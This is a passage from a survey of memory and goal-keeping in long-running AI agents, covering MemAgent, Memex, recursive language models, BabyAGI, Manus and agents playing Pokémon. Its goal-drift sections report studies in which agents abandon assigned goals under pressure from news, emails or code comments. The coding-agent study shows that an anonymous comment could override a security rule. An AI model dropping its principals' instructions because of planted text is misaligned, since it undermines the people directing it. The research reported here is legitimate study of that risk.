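If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one −0.25. Every memory update in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so an early update that saved a useful fact gets credit for the correct answer at the end. Nobody has to label which facts the model should have kept.

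However, the training signal is crude. The longest training documents had 60,000 tokens, or 12 chunks. If the model makes 11 good updates and one bad one and the attempt fails, training discourages all 12 equally. Chen and colleagues found the same problem throughout research on long tasks, where a single score at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

The training worked well on the main test, which required the model to combine facts from separate Wikipedia passages hidden among irrelevant ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 14-billion-parameter MemAgent, a related Qwen model with a million-token window, and a simple system that retrieves the eight passages most similar to the question.

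| Document length in tokens | Qwen2.5-14B, million-token window | Eight retrieved passages | MemAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 60.16 | 78.12 | 80.47 |
| 224,000 | 37.50 | 78.12 | 77.34 |
| 896,000 | 0.00 | 74.22 | 75.78 |
| 3.5 million | not run | 64.84 | 71.09 |

MemAgent lost only about nine points between the shortest and the longest documents, although the longest were almost 60 times as long as any it was trained on. The same chunk-by-chunk method without reinforcement learning beat the ordinary models, but its scores fell substantially as documents grew. Simple retrieval fell clearly behind MemAgent only on the longest documents. Yu and colleagues built 128 test questions for each length, so one question is worth 0.8 points, and gaps of one or two points mean little.

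A memory that overwrites itself can permanently lose facts. In one example, the model had to find the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier had worked as a software engineer. By update 60, the memory was full of unrelated companies' locations. At update 289, the model read and noted that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai. One update later, it moved the entry to the end of the memory, where the length limit cut it off before the word "Mumbai". While tidying the memory at update 317, the model attached another entry's location, Faridabad, to Tata. It did not find that Warrier had worked for Tata until update 433, and it then concluded that the answer was Faridabad.

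The method can also fail because of the order in which the model reads the facts. In another question, the model had to identify the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. At update 143, it read that Brian Doyle-Murray is the older brother of Bill Murray, but it didn't save this because nothing yet indicated that Doyle-Murray mattered. When it read at update 215 that he was a guest star in the episode, it could not go back to the earlier text.

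### Memex(RL): a short index to full records

Memex, the agent in *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), avoids this kind of loss by keeping the originals. It has two memory functions. One replaces the working history with a short summary and saves detailed records in a database, each under a name the agent chooses. The other takes a name and returns the exact record. The summary includes an index of the names, with a brief description of each record.

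In one example, the agent is fixing a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It has searched the code, read two excerpts and written a script that reproduces the bug. This history takes up about 5,400 tokens. The agent replaces it with a summary of about 300 tokens that contains its next steps and six index entries. One entry links to lines 140–206 of a file, with a note that they contain the inconsistency. When the agent needs those lines again, it retrieves the record instead of repeating the search.

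The agent can write a record in its own words or have the harness copy a passage exactly. For an exact copy, the agent gives short phrases from the beginning, middle and end of the passage, and the harness finds the text between them. This lets the agent save code or long identification numbers without retyping them.

The index partly solves memory blindness, because the agent can see that a record exists. But a vague description can still hide what the record contains, and every entry takes up more of the window. Wang and colleagues prove that Memex can decide as well as an agent that sees its entire history, provided that the summary always leads to a limited set of records containing everything the decision requires. The proof doesn't show that a model can learn to write such summaries.

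The harness reports the size of the working history at every step but doesn't force a compaction. The agent learns when to compact from this reward:

R = R_task − P_context − P_redundancy − P_format

R_task is the score for completing the task. The other three terms are penalties between 0 and 1. P_redundancy is the share of ordinary tool calls that repeat an earlier call when nothing has changed in between. P_format is the share of tool calls with faulty syntax. P_context measures how far the working history C exceeds a threshold τ over the T steps of the task:

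P_context = min(1, Σ max(0, Cₜ − τ) / (τT))

Suppose an agent completes a task in 20 steps with a threshold of 8,000 tokens, and its history is 12,000 tokens long on five of those steps. The total excess is 20,000 tokens, and dividing that by 8,000 × 20 gives a penalty of 0.125. If two of its 16 ordinary tool calls were needless repeats, it loses another 0.125. With no syntax errors and a score of 1 for success, its reward is 0.75. Like MemAgent's training, this method passes the final reward back to every stretch of work between compactions.

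Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Its success rate rose from 24.2% to 85.6%, and the average peak length of its working history per task fell from 16,934 tokens to 9,634. The trained agent compacted its history about three times per task instead of 6.5, but it read back six or seven records from its archive instead of one.

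Wang and colleagues changed the game so that the agent could look around only once, and they cut every summary to 300 tokens, so after a compaction the agent could recover the names of places only from its stored records. They also compared the agent before and after training, so part of the gain may come from learning the game. A comparison with a trained agent that used an ordinary running summary would have been more informative.

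### Recursive Language Models: searching the input with code

In Memex, text enters the context window before the agent archives it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep even the user's input outside the window. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, its opening and a way to access it. The model writes code to search the text, print small parts of it or divide it into pieces. The code can also send pieces to other language models and store their answers in new variables. The main model receives long printouts only in shortened form.

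Suppose the input is a list of thousands of trivia questions, and the task is to count those about places. A search for "where" would miss questions like "Which city hosted the 1936 Olympics?", so the main model writes code that sends 100 questions at a time to a smaller model for labeling, then counts the labels. The main model never has to read the list. It can also return a variable as its final answer, so the answer can be longer than anything it could write in a single output.

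Zhang and colleagues compared this method with an agent that repeatedly summarises what it has read. They also tested OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, with the input saved as a file. All the systems in this table used GPT-5 for the main work.

| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compacting agent | OpenCode with a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code base | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
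| Research across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

The compacting agent did fairly well on the research questions, whose answers depend on a few documents. It failed at finding pairs, because almost any entry might match any other and a summary has to leave some entries out. The input for that task was only 32,000 tokens, which fit easily in GPT-5's context window, so the difficulty came from the number of comparisons. When the helper models could call their own helpers, up to three levels deep, the score rose to 76.0.

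On the first two tasks, the coding agent with a file did slightly better than the recursive model, which fits Letta's finding about file tools. Most of the benefit on those tasks comes from keeping the text outside the context window and searching it. Calls to other models make a large difference when the answer depends on nearly every entry.

The GPT-5 comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the summaries, while the recursive model could call GPT-5-mini. They did this only in the GPT-5 runs. With Qwen3-Coder, the recursive model led on all four tasks, but by only four to seven points on the first three. On the fourth, finding pairs, it scored 23.1 and the compacting agent scored 0.31.

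The method also depends on the model's ability to write working code. Qwen3-Coder made many syntax errors, and when its helpers could call further helpers, the errors multiplied. Its score on labelling and counting fell from 48.0 to 26.0, below the compacting agent's 44.1. Costs are usually modest but unpredictable, because a run that goes wrong can trigger many extra calls.

### Whether trained memory carries over to other tasks

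There is encouraging evidence that MemAgent's training transfers to closely related tasks, but little evidence that it transfers further. Yu and colleagues tested MemAgent on five other sets of questions about documents, one of which came from the same source as the training questions. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 51.0, compared with 42.0 for the original Qwen model. The smaller version improved on all five sets, raising its average from 34.7 to 48.2. Its smallest gain was on questions about stories, from 19.0 to 21.5. On summaries of government reports, the larger version gained almost three points and the smaller one practically nothing.

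Some of the improvement may come from extra training in answering questions rather than from the memory method. QwenLong-L1, a larger model that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning to read long documents, averaged 50.7 without MemAgent's memory. MemAgent also has the question available while it reads, which makes it easier to decide what to keep. A personal assistant has to save facts before anyone asks about them, which these tests don't cover.

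Zhang and colleagues found that skill in managing the input can transfer between tasks. After they trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working as a recursive model on other tasks, its results on their four test tasks improved by a median of 28%. In another experiment, they trained a smaller model to find two hidden items in 64,000 tokens, and it improved at finding eight in a million tokens. These models learned to inspect a text and divide up the work, which is useful for many kinds of input.

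There is less evidence for agents that act over many steps. Wang and colleagues trained and tested Memex on the same modified game. In *ActiveMem*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small separate controller to add, update and delete memories while the main model stays unchanged. With SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, their system raised the score on ALFWorld from 18.96 to 73.26, and it also did well on web questions, mathematics and programming. They describe these results as evidence of generalisation. A stricter test would train the controller on one kind of task and use it on another without further training.

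## BabyAGI and Manus: task lists that set priorities and keep the goal in view

The memory systems described so far mainly help an agent recall facts and past events. On a long job, an agent also has to keep track of its goal and decide what to do next. BabyAGI, a small program from 2023, does this with a queue of tasks that a language model re-ranks after every step. Fortune (2023) reported that its creator, Yohei Nakajima, is mainly an investor and was surprised when software developers began running his code.

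### BabyAGI's loop

The user gives BabyAGI an objective, and the program repeats the same cycle:

1. It takes the first task from the queue.
2. A model carries out the task, with related results from earlier tasks in its prompt.
3. The program stores the result and its embedding in a vector database for later searches by meaning.
4. A model reads the result and proposes new tasks.
5. A model re-ranks the whole queue.

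Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that the agent stores results in external memory and triages its tasks. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, wrote a version with separate components for carrying out, creating and ranking tasks.

Nakajima's original program could not act on its answers. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Given a task such as phoning the town hall, the program would only write text about the call. LangChain and other developers soon built versions that could act.

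### How the queue can grow and circle

In this invented run, the objective is to organise a street party, and every result leads to three new tasks.

| Pass | Task carried out | New tasks | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what the party needs | Choose a date; book a band; get a street permit | 3 |
| 2 | Choose a date | Ask neighbours about weekends; check the band's free dates; look up the usual weather | 5 |
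| 3 | Check the band's free dates | Compare three bands; set a budget; ask neighbours about music | 7 |

Each pass removes one task and adds k new ones. If the queue starts with L₀ tasks, its length after n passes is

Lₙ = L₀ + n(k − 1)

If the queue starts with one task and k = 3, it holds 41 tasks after 20 passes. It shrinks only if each task produces fewer than one new task on average. Over those 20 passes, the program makes 60 model calls, but only 20 carry out tasks, while the other 40 create and rank them.

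Re-ranking doesn't shorten the queue, and it can keep the agent returning to the same tasks. Suppose the model now puts "set a budget" first and concludes that the budget depends on the band's fee. It adds "compare the bands' fees", moves that to the top, and concludes that the choice of band depends on the budget. It then adds "agree on a spending limit", which is the first task reworded. Each ranking looks reasonable by itself, but the agent makes no progress and the permit task remains undone.

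A fixed criterion would prevent this. For instance, the program could rank tasks by slack, the days until the deadline minus the days the task takes. If the party is in 30 days, a permit that takes 21 days has nine days of slack, and booking a band, which takes five days, has 25. The permit comes first and stays there until the agent applies for it. Ranking by slack requires reasonable estimates of how long tasks take. It also doesn't stop the model from adding pointless tasks, so the program needs a limit on new tasks or a check for duplicates as well.

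### Manus and its to-do file

Manus, a general-purpose agent launched in March 2025, used a task list mainly as an anchor. Ji (2025), a co-founder of the company who designed the agent, reports in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that a typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls, enough for the model to wander off topic or forget an early goal. On complex tasks, the agent wrote a file called todo.md and rewrote it as it worked, ticking off finished items. Each rewrite put the current plan at the end of the context window. Ji says the aim was to counter models' poor use of text in the middle of long inputs, which Liu and colleagues had measured in 2023.

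A list of open items may also help keep an agent from declaring a half-finished job done, a failure that Chen and colleagues name alongside drift from the goal. Anthropic's coding harness, described in a later section, uses a list of features for this purpose.

Adding the plan at the end also saves money. Manus reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes, so most of its computation goes into processing input. Providers can reuse earlier computation only up to the first changed token, and adding a new copy of the plan at the end leaves the earlier text unchanged. With Claude Sonnet, reused input cost $0.30 per million tokens in mid-2025 and other input cost $3. If the plan is at the start of a 60,000-token history, editing it raises the price of reading that history from about 2 cents to 18.

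However, earlier copies of the list stay in the history until the harness removes them, so the model's context contains several near-identical plans, and the model has to treat the last one as current.

### Restorable text and visible errors

Manus also uses files as external memory. The harness can drop a web page from the context window if it keeps the address, or a document if it keeps the file's location, so the agent can open either again. Ji argues that dropped content should be recoverable because nobody can reliably predict which observation will matter ten steps later. Saving a copy of a web page is safer than keeping only its address, since the page can change or disappear.

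In an October 2025 webinar, published as *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji said that the quality of most models' work starts to decline at around 128,000 to 200,000 tokens, even if their context windows hold a million. At that point, he said, Manus might shorten the oldest half of the tool calls to addresses and file names. It keeps the newer calls in full, because the model would otherwise imitate the shortened ones and leave out necessary details.

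When this no longer frees much room, a model summarises the history from the full records. The harness sometimes saves the entire history to a searchable file first. The model fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the user's goal, the files it has changed and where it stopped. Having a field for the goal makes the model less likely to leave it out by accident.

Manus also keeps failed actions in the context window. Ji argues that a model is less likely to repeat an action if it can see the error message that action caused. In *AMBER*, web agents repeated rejected actions more often when they rewrote their memories, which supports his argument.

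But a visible history can also mislead an agent. When Manus reviewed 20 résumés in a row, it often repeated similar actions because its context window was full of them. To counter this, Ji slightly varied the wording and format of the records.

### Why Manus replaced the file

By October, Manus no longer used todo.md. Ji said in the webinar that in March or April, updating the list had taken up "maybe one third" of the actions in some tasks. This was a rough estimate made in conversation. His July post had recommended the method without mentioning these extra actions.

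A separate planner agent now manages the plan, and the main agent calls it like any other tool. Ji said the planner can review the work from a different perspective and run on a different model. He also said the old file still works and can produce good results, so the change was mainly meant to save tokens and steps. He gave no measurements of how often either design kept an agent on its goal, but researchers have tested that question in controlled experiments.

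### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment fund, where an agent bought and sold shares each quarter. The system prompt, the instructions at the start of the window, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the other goal, but none contained a direct order to switch.

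The researchers compared each test run with a baseline run without such pressure. For each run, they calculated φ, the share of the available budget that the agent invested in shares that fit its goal. The drift score for purchases is

drift = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and the maximum is 1. The researchers ran each test with 20 random seeds on four models from 2024.

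Agents given a plain statement of their goal kept to it poorly. Those told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. The researchers then told agents that the assigned goal was their only one, and that they should spend their whole budget on it and ignore the other goal. This stronger wording significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals, and nearly eliminated it.

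It was not enough when the agent had to change course. In another test, the instructions told the agent to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain state, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even in those with 64 steps of profit-seeking (more than 90,000 tokens). Agents failed more often by keeping the old shares than by buying more of them.

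Arike and colleagues also examined why the agents drifted. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that agents imitate their earlier behaviour. The researchers call this second result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

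An anchor such as Ji's to-do file addresses distance by moving the plan closer to the model's next decision. But if imitation causes more of the drift, the model may still copy dozens of examples of the agent doing something else, even with the goal nearby. Ji's experience with the résumés also suggests that imitation contributes to the drift.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Most newer models do not drift under the original pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with a strengthened goal statement and models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

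The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted GPT-4o mini's behaviour and generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in versions that reason at length before acting. These versions usually recognised the correct goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently kept to the goal.

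A more explicit anchor helped some models. When the instructions stated that the agent must use its whole budget, including money tied up in shares it already held, GPT-5 mini complied consistently, where before it had done so imperfectly. Most others improved slightly or not at all. A model that is trying to follow its instructions can therefore appear to drift from its goal if they leave out a necessary step.

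An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context window. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a rule in a file that the harness copied into the system prompt, then had coding agents work through 12 requests on code containing comments that opposed the rule. In one test, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the comments were requests for a new security check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it had broken the rule in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke it.

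GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 readily gave up some rules that weakened security or privacy, but seldom gave up rules that protected them. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes followed comments that argued against anonymising user data. The rules were somewhat contrived, and breaking a rule that says to write passwords into the code may be good engineering. But nothing in the comments proved who had written them, so anyone who could edit the code could have used a false security warning to override a legitimate instruction.

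### What reminders achieve

Repeating a goal partway through a conversation can reduce drift with little overhead. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used small open models to play customers of a shop or an airline, each with a personal profile and a goal. In some conversations, the researchers restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. The harness inserts these reminders, so the model doesn't have to use an action to restate the goal, whereas Manus had to use actions to update its file.

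The researchers measured how far each model departed from GPT-4.1, a stronger model that they used as a reference. For every possible next token y, the tested model gives a probability q(y) and GPT-4.1 gives p(y). The divergence is

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y))

and is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. Dongre and colleagues found that D did not keep growing as conversations went on, but moved around a stable level. They estimated that level by fitting the change from one turn to the next to a straight line:

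Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, a high divergence tends to fall and a low one to rise. The average change is zero at D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders lowered this level by about 14%, from 20.4 to 17.6. For example, if b were −0.5 and a were 10.2, D* would be 20.4, and a divergence of 24 would fall by an average of 1.8 at the next turn.

The divergence is an imperfect measure of drift, because a model can word a reply differently from GPT-4.1 and still pursue the goal. However, the scores another model gave the replies were also higher with reminders, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale. In some cases, drift resumed a few turns after a reminder. The conversations were short and the models played customers, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent needs reminders over hundreds of steps.

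### Ranking patients by a fixed rule

BabyAGI's model had to set priorities without fixed criteria. By contrast, Menon and colleagues tested an agent that orders the queue in a simulated emergency room by one explicit rule, which puts insured patients before uninsured ones. At each step, up to four new patients arrive, up to four leave the queue to see a doctor, and each critically ill patient has a 20% chance of dying. Messages from the administration and patient deaths pressure the agent to rank by medical need instead.

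The drift score is the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by the number of pairs that could be in the wrong order. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four such pairs. If one uninsured patient is first and the other is last, the first is wrongly ahead of both insured patients, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

Most of the newer models kept drift low for 45 steps. When they took over from GPT-4o mini, they also recovered better than in the trading test, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting by one rule is easier than managing a portfolio. Each experiment used only five random seeds.

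A low score means the agent kept putting insured patients ahead of dying ones. The test measures how well an agent obeys a ranking rule, which can be clear and still be bad. It doesn't show how well agents set priorities when they must weigh a task's value against the time it takes, as with the street permit, or against several business deadlines.

### When the plan is out of date

An anchor is useful only while its content is right. Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to a conference, and its list includes "book the 9:10 train". It then reads that the line will be closed that day. The goal still holds, but the item has to change, and the agent can correct it when rewriting the list. If the agent just copies the item, the outdated instruction moves to the end of the context window, the position Ji chose because recent text attracts attention. Chen and colleagues define coherence as consistency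 with a single *evolving* representation of the goal and the plan, which allows for such corrections.

Changing the anchor may not change an agent's behaviour. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profits for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions, without adding a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although their instructions now contained only the emissions goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched. The models that failed may have missed the edit or given more weight to their own history, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

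Stating the current goal at the end seems to help. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a simulated user changed requirements during a task, and Qwen3.5-122B had to deliver what the user finally wanted. The researchers ran 100 tasks in each condition.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Requirements never change | 0.697 |
| Requirements change, and the user restates the final ones at the end | 0.720 |
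| Requirements change, without a restatement | 0.594 |

The restatement raised the score by 0.126 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.050 to 0.202. With it, changing requirements did no measurable harm. The test covered one model, and another model simulated the user and graded the results.

A separate test with the same model suggests that the old requirements themselves cause much of the drop in performance. In this test, the user gave the final requirements at the start and only confirmed them afterwards, so the conversation had as many turns as one with changing requirements and was nearly as long. On most types of task, the results were much closer to those for a single complete request than to those for changing requirements.

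A reminder should therefore state the current goal and make clear which goal it replaces. Repeating the original instruction after the user has changed it would reinforce the wrong goal. An agent also has to undo work that served the old goal. In Menon and colleagues' longest test of switching goals, agents that had inherited a portfolio of low-emission shares from GPT-4o mini put new money into profitable shares, as instructed, but most kept at least some of the old shares.

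Deciding what should be allowed to change the anchor is harder. A report of a closed railway line should change the plan, but an anonymous comment in a file should not cancel a security rule, and the model receives both as text. One way to separate them is to let the agent revise its task list freely but let only the user change the goal and the standing rules. The planner in Manus could check the list against new evidence, but it too depends on a model to judge which evidence to trust.

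## Agents playing Pokémon: when an agent believes its own wrong notes

An agent also has to judge how much to trust its own notes. Two public experiments with old Pokémon games show what happens when an agent writes something false in its memory and later treats it as fact.

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games. The player explores a map, catches and trains creatures, wins eight badges and finally beats a champion. Getting past many obstacles depends on something the player did much earlier. In Victory Road, the last cave, the player has to push boulders using a move called Strength. To get it, the player must find gold teeth in a wildlife park and take them to the warden. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored the teeth on its first visit and had to return more than 100,000 steps later. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, it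 got back to the park quickly by following its notes.

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's first complete run of Pokémon Blue took 106,505 steps. A step is one decision by the model, which can include several button presses. Even at 100 tokens a step, the history would exceed ten million tokens, so the agent has to work from a much shorter record.

### What each agent saw and kept

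David Hershey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built Claude Plays Pokémon to learn how Claude handles very long tasks, as he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025). Claude saw the screen and a little data from the game's memory. It had separate tools for pressing buttons, navigating, and editing a "knowledge base" of its own notes. An automatic summary of an interview with Hershey on Summify puts the limit for these notes at 8,000 tokens. The harness condensed the history after 30 messages, but prompts still regularly reached 100,000 tokens.

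Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon in March 2025. His harness gave Gemini 2.5 Pro more help. It added a grid to each screenshot and described the surroundings in text, using data from the game's memory. When Zhang removed the images for a while, the model played about as well. A program also kept a map of every tile the agent had explored and counted its visits to each one.

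According to *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), Google's technical report on the model, the harness replaced the latest messages with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the existing summaries again every 1,000 turns. At that rate, a run of 106,505 turns involves about 1,065 summaries and 106 further compressions. The model also kept a list of three ranked goals and several additional ones, such as exploration and contingency plans. It couldn't write free notes, which Zhang listed only as a possible addition on his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025).

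Other instances of Gemini helped the main agent. One planned routes and another solved boulder puzzles. A critic called Guidance Gemini reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns, looked for hallucinations and suggested what to do next.

The two harnesses differ so much that the runs are not a controlled comparison of the models. As of April 2025, Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*. Gemini was further ahead in the game, but both models read the screen poorly, and only Gemini had detailed text labels and a map to make up for it. Zhang asked viewers not to treat his project as a benchmark.

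### False goals and repeated actions

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. It could stick to a goal for a long time. In one run, it lost to a gym leader who uses water creatures. It then spent over 24 hours training two creatures that are strong against water, and won the rematch.

The same persistence did harm when the goal was wrong. The *Gemini 2.5* report describes "context poisoning", in which false statements about the game entered many parts of the agent's context, including the goals and the summary. Despite the name, no outsider had planted these statements. The agent pursued impossible or irrelevant goals as a result, and the false statements often took a very long time to undo.

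One result was the "black-out" strategy, in which the agent sometimes made its whole team faint on purpose to leave a place instead of walking out. When all the player's creatures faint, the game moves the player to the nearest Pokémon Center, a kind of hospital, and takes half the player's money. In another case, the agent planned to enter a house and come out again in the hope that a guard would have moved. *On getting unstuck* (2026) reports that Claude also repeatedly knocked out its own team in the mistaken belief that it might reappear somewhere new.

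Once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent also tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts over a million tokens. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but it resembles the imitation of past behaviour that Arike and colleagues found in their trading agents.

The instance of Gemini that planned routes also often worked with more than 100,000 tokens, yet it found paths of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150, so context length alone doesn't explain the main agent's repetition. The route planner had one well-defined problem to solve, while the main agent had to choose its next action after reading a long record of its own earlier choices.

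Frequent summaries reduce repetition by keeping the history short, but each one is another chance to make a mistake part of the agent's lasting record.

### The search for the tea

In the original games, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants tea. Pokémon Blue contains no tea, but Gemini had learned about both versions in training. Several times it concluded that it needed the tea, and it spent many hours trying to find it or give it to the guard.

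Such a belief could spread through the agent's goals and summaries. The model confuses the two versions and adds "find the tea" to its list of goals. Within 100 turns, it writes a summary that mentions the search, and the harness discards the messages in which the idea first came up. The model then reads about the tea in both the goals and the summary, so it plans more searches, which go into the next summary. By the time the harness compresses the summaries, the original guess may read like an established fact. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) also identifies the goals list as the place where a hallucination becomes something the agent pursues.

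The agent's record then makes the mistake hard to correct. The goal and the summaries look like separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from one guess. The messages that might have shown it was a guess are gone. If the model removes the tea from its goals, the summaries still mention it, and the model may add it again.

A failed search is also weak evidence that the thing doesn't exist. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that there is tea in the game, and considers 50 hiding places equally likely. After it has searched a share s of them without success, its confidence should be

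P = 0.95(1 − s) / (0.95(1 − s) + 0.05)

This is about 90% after 25 places and still 66% after 45. Even an agent with perfect memory would therefore have good reason to keep looking for a long time. An agent whose summaries omit the places it has searched may search the same rooms again and never reach the point where it has good reason to stop.

### Critics, fresh starts and checks against the screen

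A critic can catch a slip that the main model missed, but it is a poor safeguard against a mistake both are prone to make. Guidance Gemini was the same model with different instructions. It had the same training and read the same context, so it was likely to make the same mistake about the tea. Its suggestions came from that training, and Zhang warned that they were often incorrect or incomplete. The *Gemini 2.5* report names the critic as one cause of the agent's fixations. Claude's harness also had a critic until Hershey removed it, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game without one.

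For Gemini's second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it were completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. The agent avoided several hallucinations based on other Pokémon games, though the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge. The second run took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first, but the instruction wasn't the only change, because Zhang had finished developing the harness by then and was using a newer version of the model.

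An agent that clears out its notes can delete good ones along with false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 once wrote down what the floor switches in Victory Road look like, which helped it with later puzzles. It then deleted the note while tidying its memory.

Leaving a problem alone for a while sometimes worked better. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around a gym in search of an entrance. It tried to pass through walls and cut through the roof, but it needed to cut down a tree. It eventually gave up, and when it came back over 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. The failed attempts had presumably left its context window by then, but with only one case, luck could also explain the success.

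The surest remedy is to check a note against the game. Zhang's map did part of this automatically, using a program that recorded each tile from the game's memory, so the model couldn't add an imagined door to the map. In *Research Notes*, a developer gave models a tool for attaching permanent labels to places on the map. Claude no longer forgot that it had seen the Pokémon Center, but the tool helped only marginally overall. Because the model wrote the labels, a misreading could also become permanent.

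Checking the screen also works only if the model can read it. *Claude plays Pokemon* notes that Claude often mistook its own character for somebody else. Opus 4.5 saw much better than earlier versions, but it mistook a grey wall for an elevator when it was trying hard to find one. Its errors were most common near its goal, where an accurate check would have been most useful.

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 a tool that saves screenshots for later reference. In one town, the model mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop because of its blue roof. When it later saw a building marked "Mart", it looked back at its screenshot and worked out that the first building was probably the Center. If it had kept only a written note labeled "shop", the note would have preserved the error. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes the tool as useful but not decisive.

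### How note-keeping changed

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes of an older and a newer model after about 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files and was still in the second town. It wrote down what characters said, whether or not that was useful, and two of its files covered the same facts about caterpillar creatures. Claude Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and kept ten files, sorted into folders. One file held lessons from its failures, such as how to beat a creature that puts its opponents to sleep.

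Models also got better at using their notes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took notes diligently but seldom seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 consulted its notes regularly, and once it had written down how to do something, it could usually do it again.

The more an agent relies on its notes, the more a false one can set it back. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that one wrong assumption in Opus 4.5's notes could hold it up for days. A weak claim can go unnoticed even in a well-organised file. Opus 4.6 recorded a wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along 20 tiles and noted the step number, but not how it had checked. If it had missed a door there, the note would have discouraged it from looking again.

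### The runs of 2025 and 2026

Claude needed three more versions to get from the middle of the game to the end. Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co., a large office building, after 29,000 steps, then spent just over 50,000 inside looking for a key card. The card lay on the floor, but the model treated items on the ground as worthless, and when it noticed the card, it often mistook it for a person and ignored it. It later spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers, repeatedly misidentifying which switch did what and writing its mistakes down. *Claude plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026) reports that by early 2026, it had all eight badges but was stuck in Victory Road at 230,000 steps.

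Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only 30,000 steps, but got stuck there for months because it didn't recognise the switches that the boulders had to cover. Opus 4.7 recognised them and finished the game in May 2026. Better vision was decisive, but good notes also helped the model quickly solve boulder puzzles it had to repeat.

The step counts exaggerate some of this progress because Hershey let Opus 4.7 enter longer sequences of button presses in one step. One commenter suspects that Opus 4.7 needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. Nobody has run the older models in the new harness.

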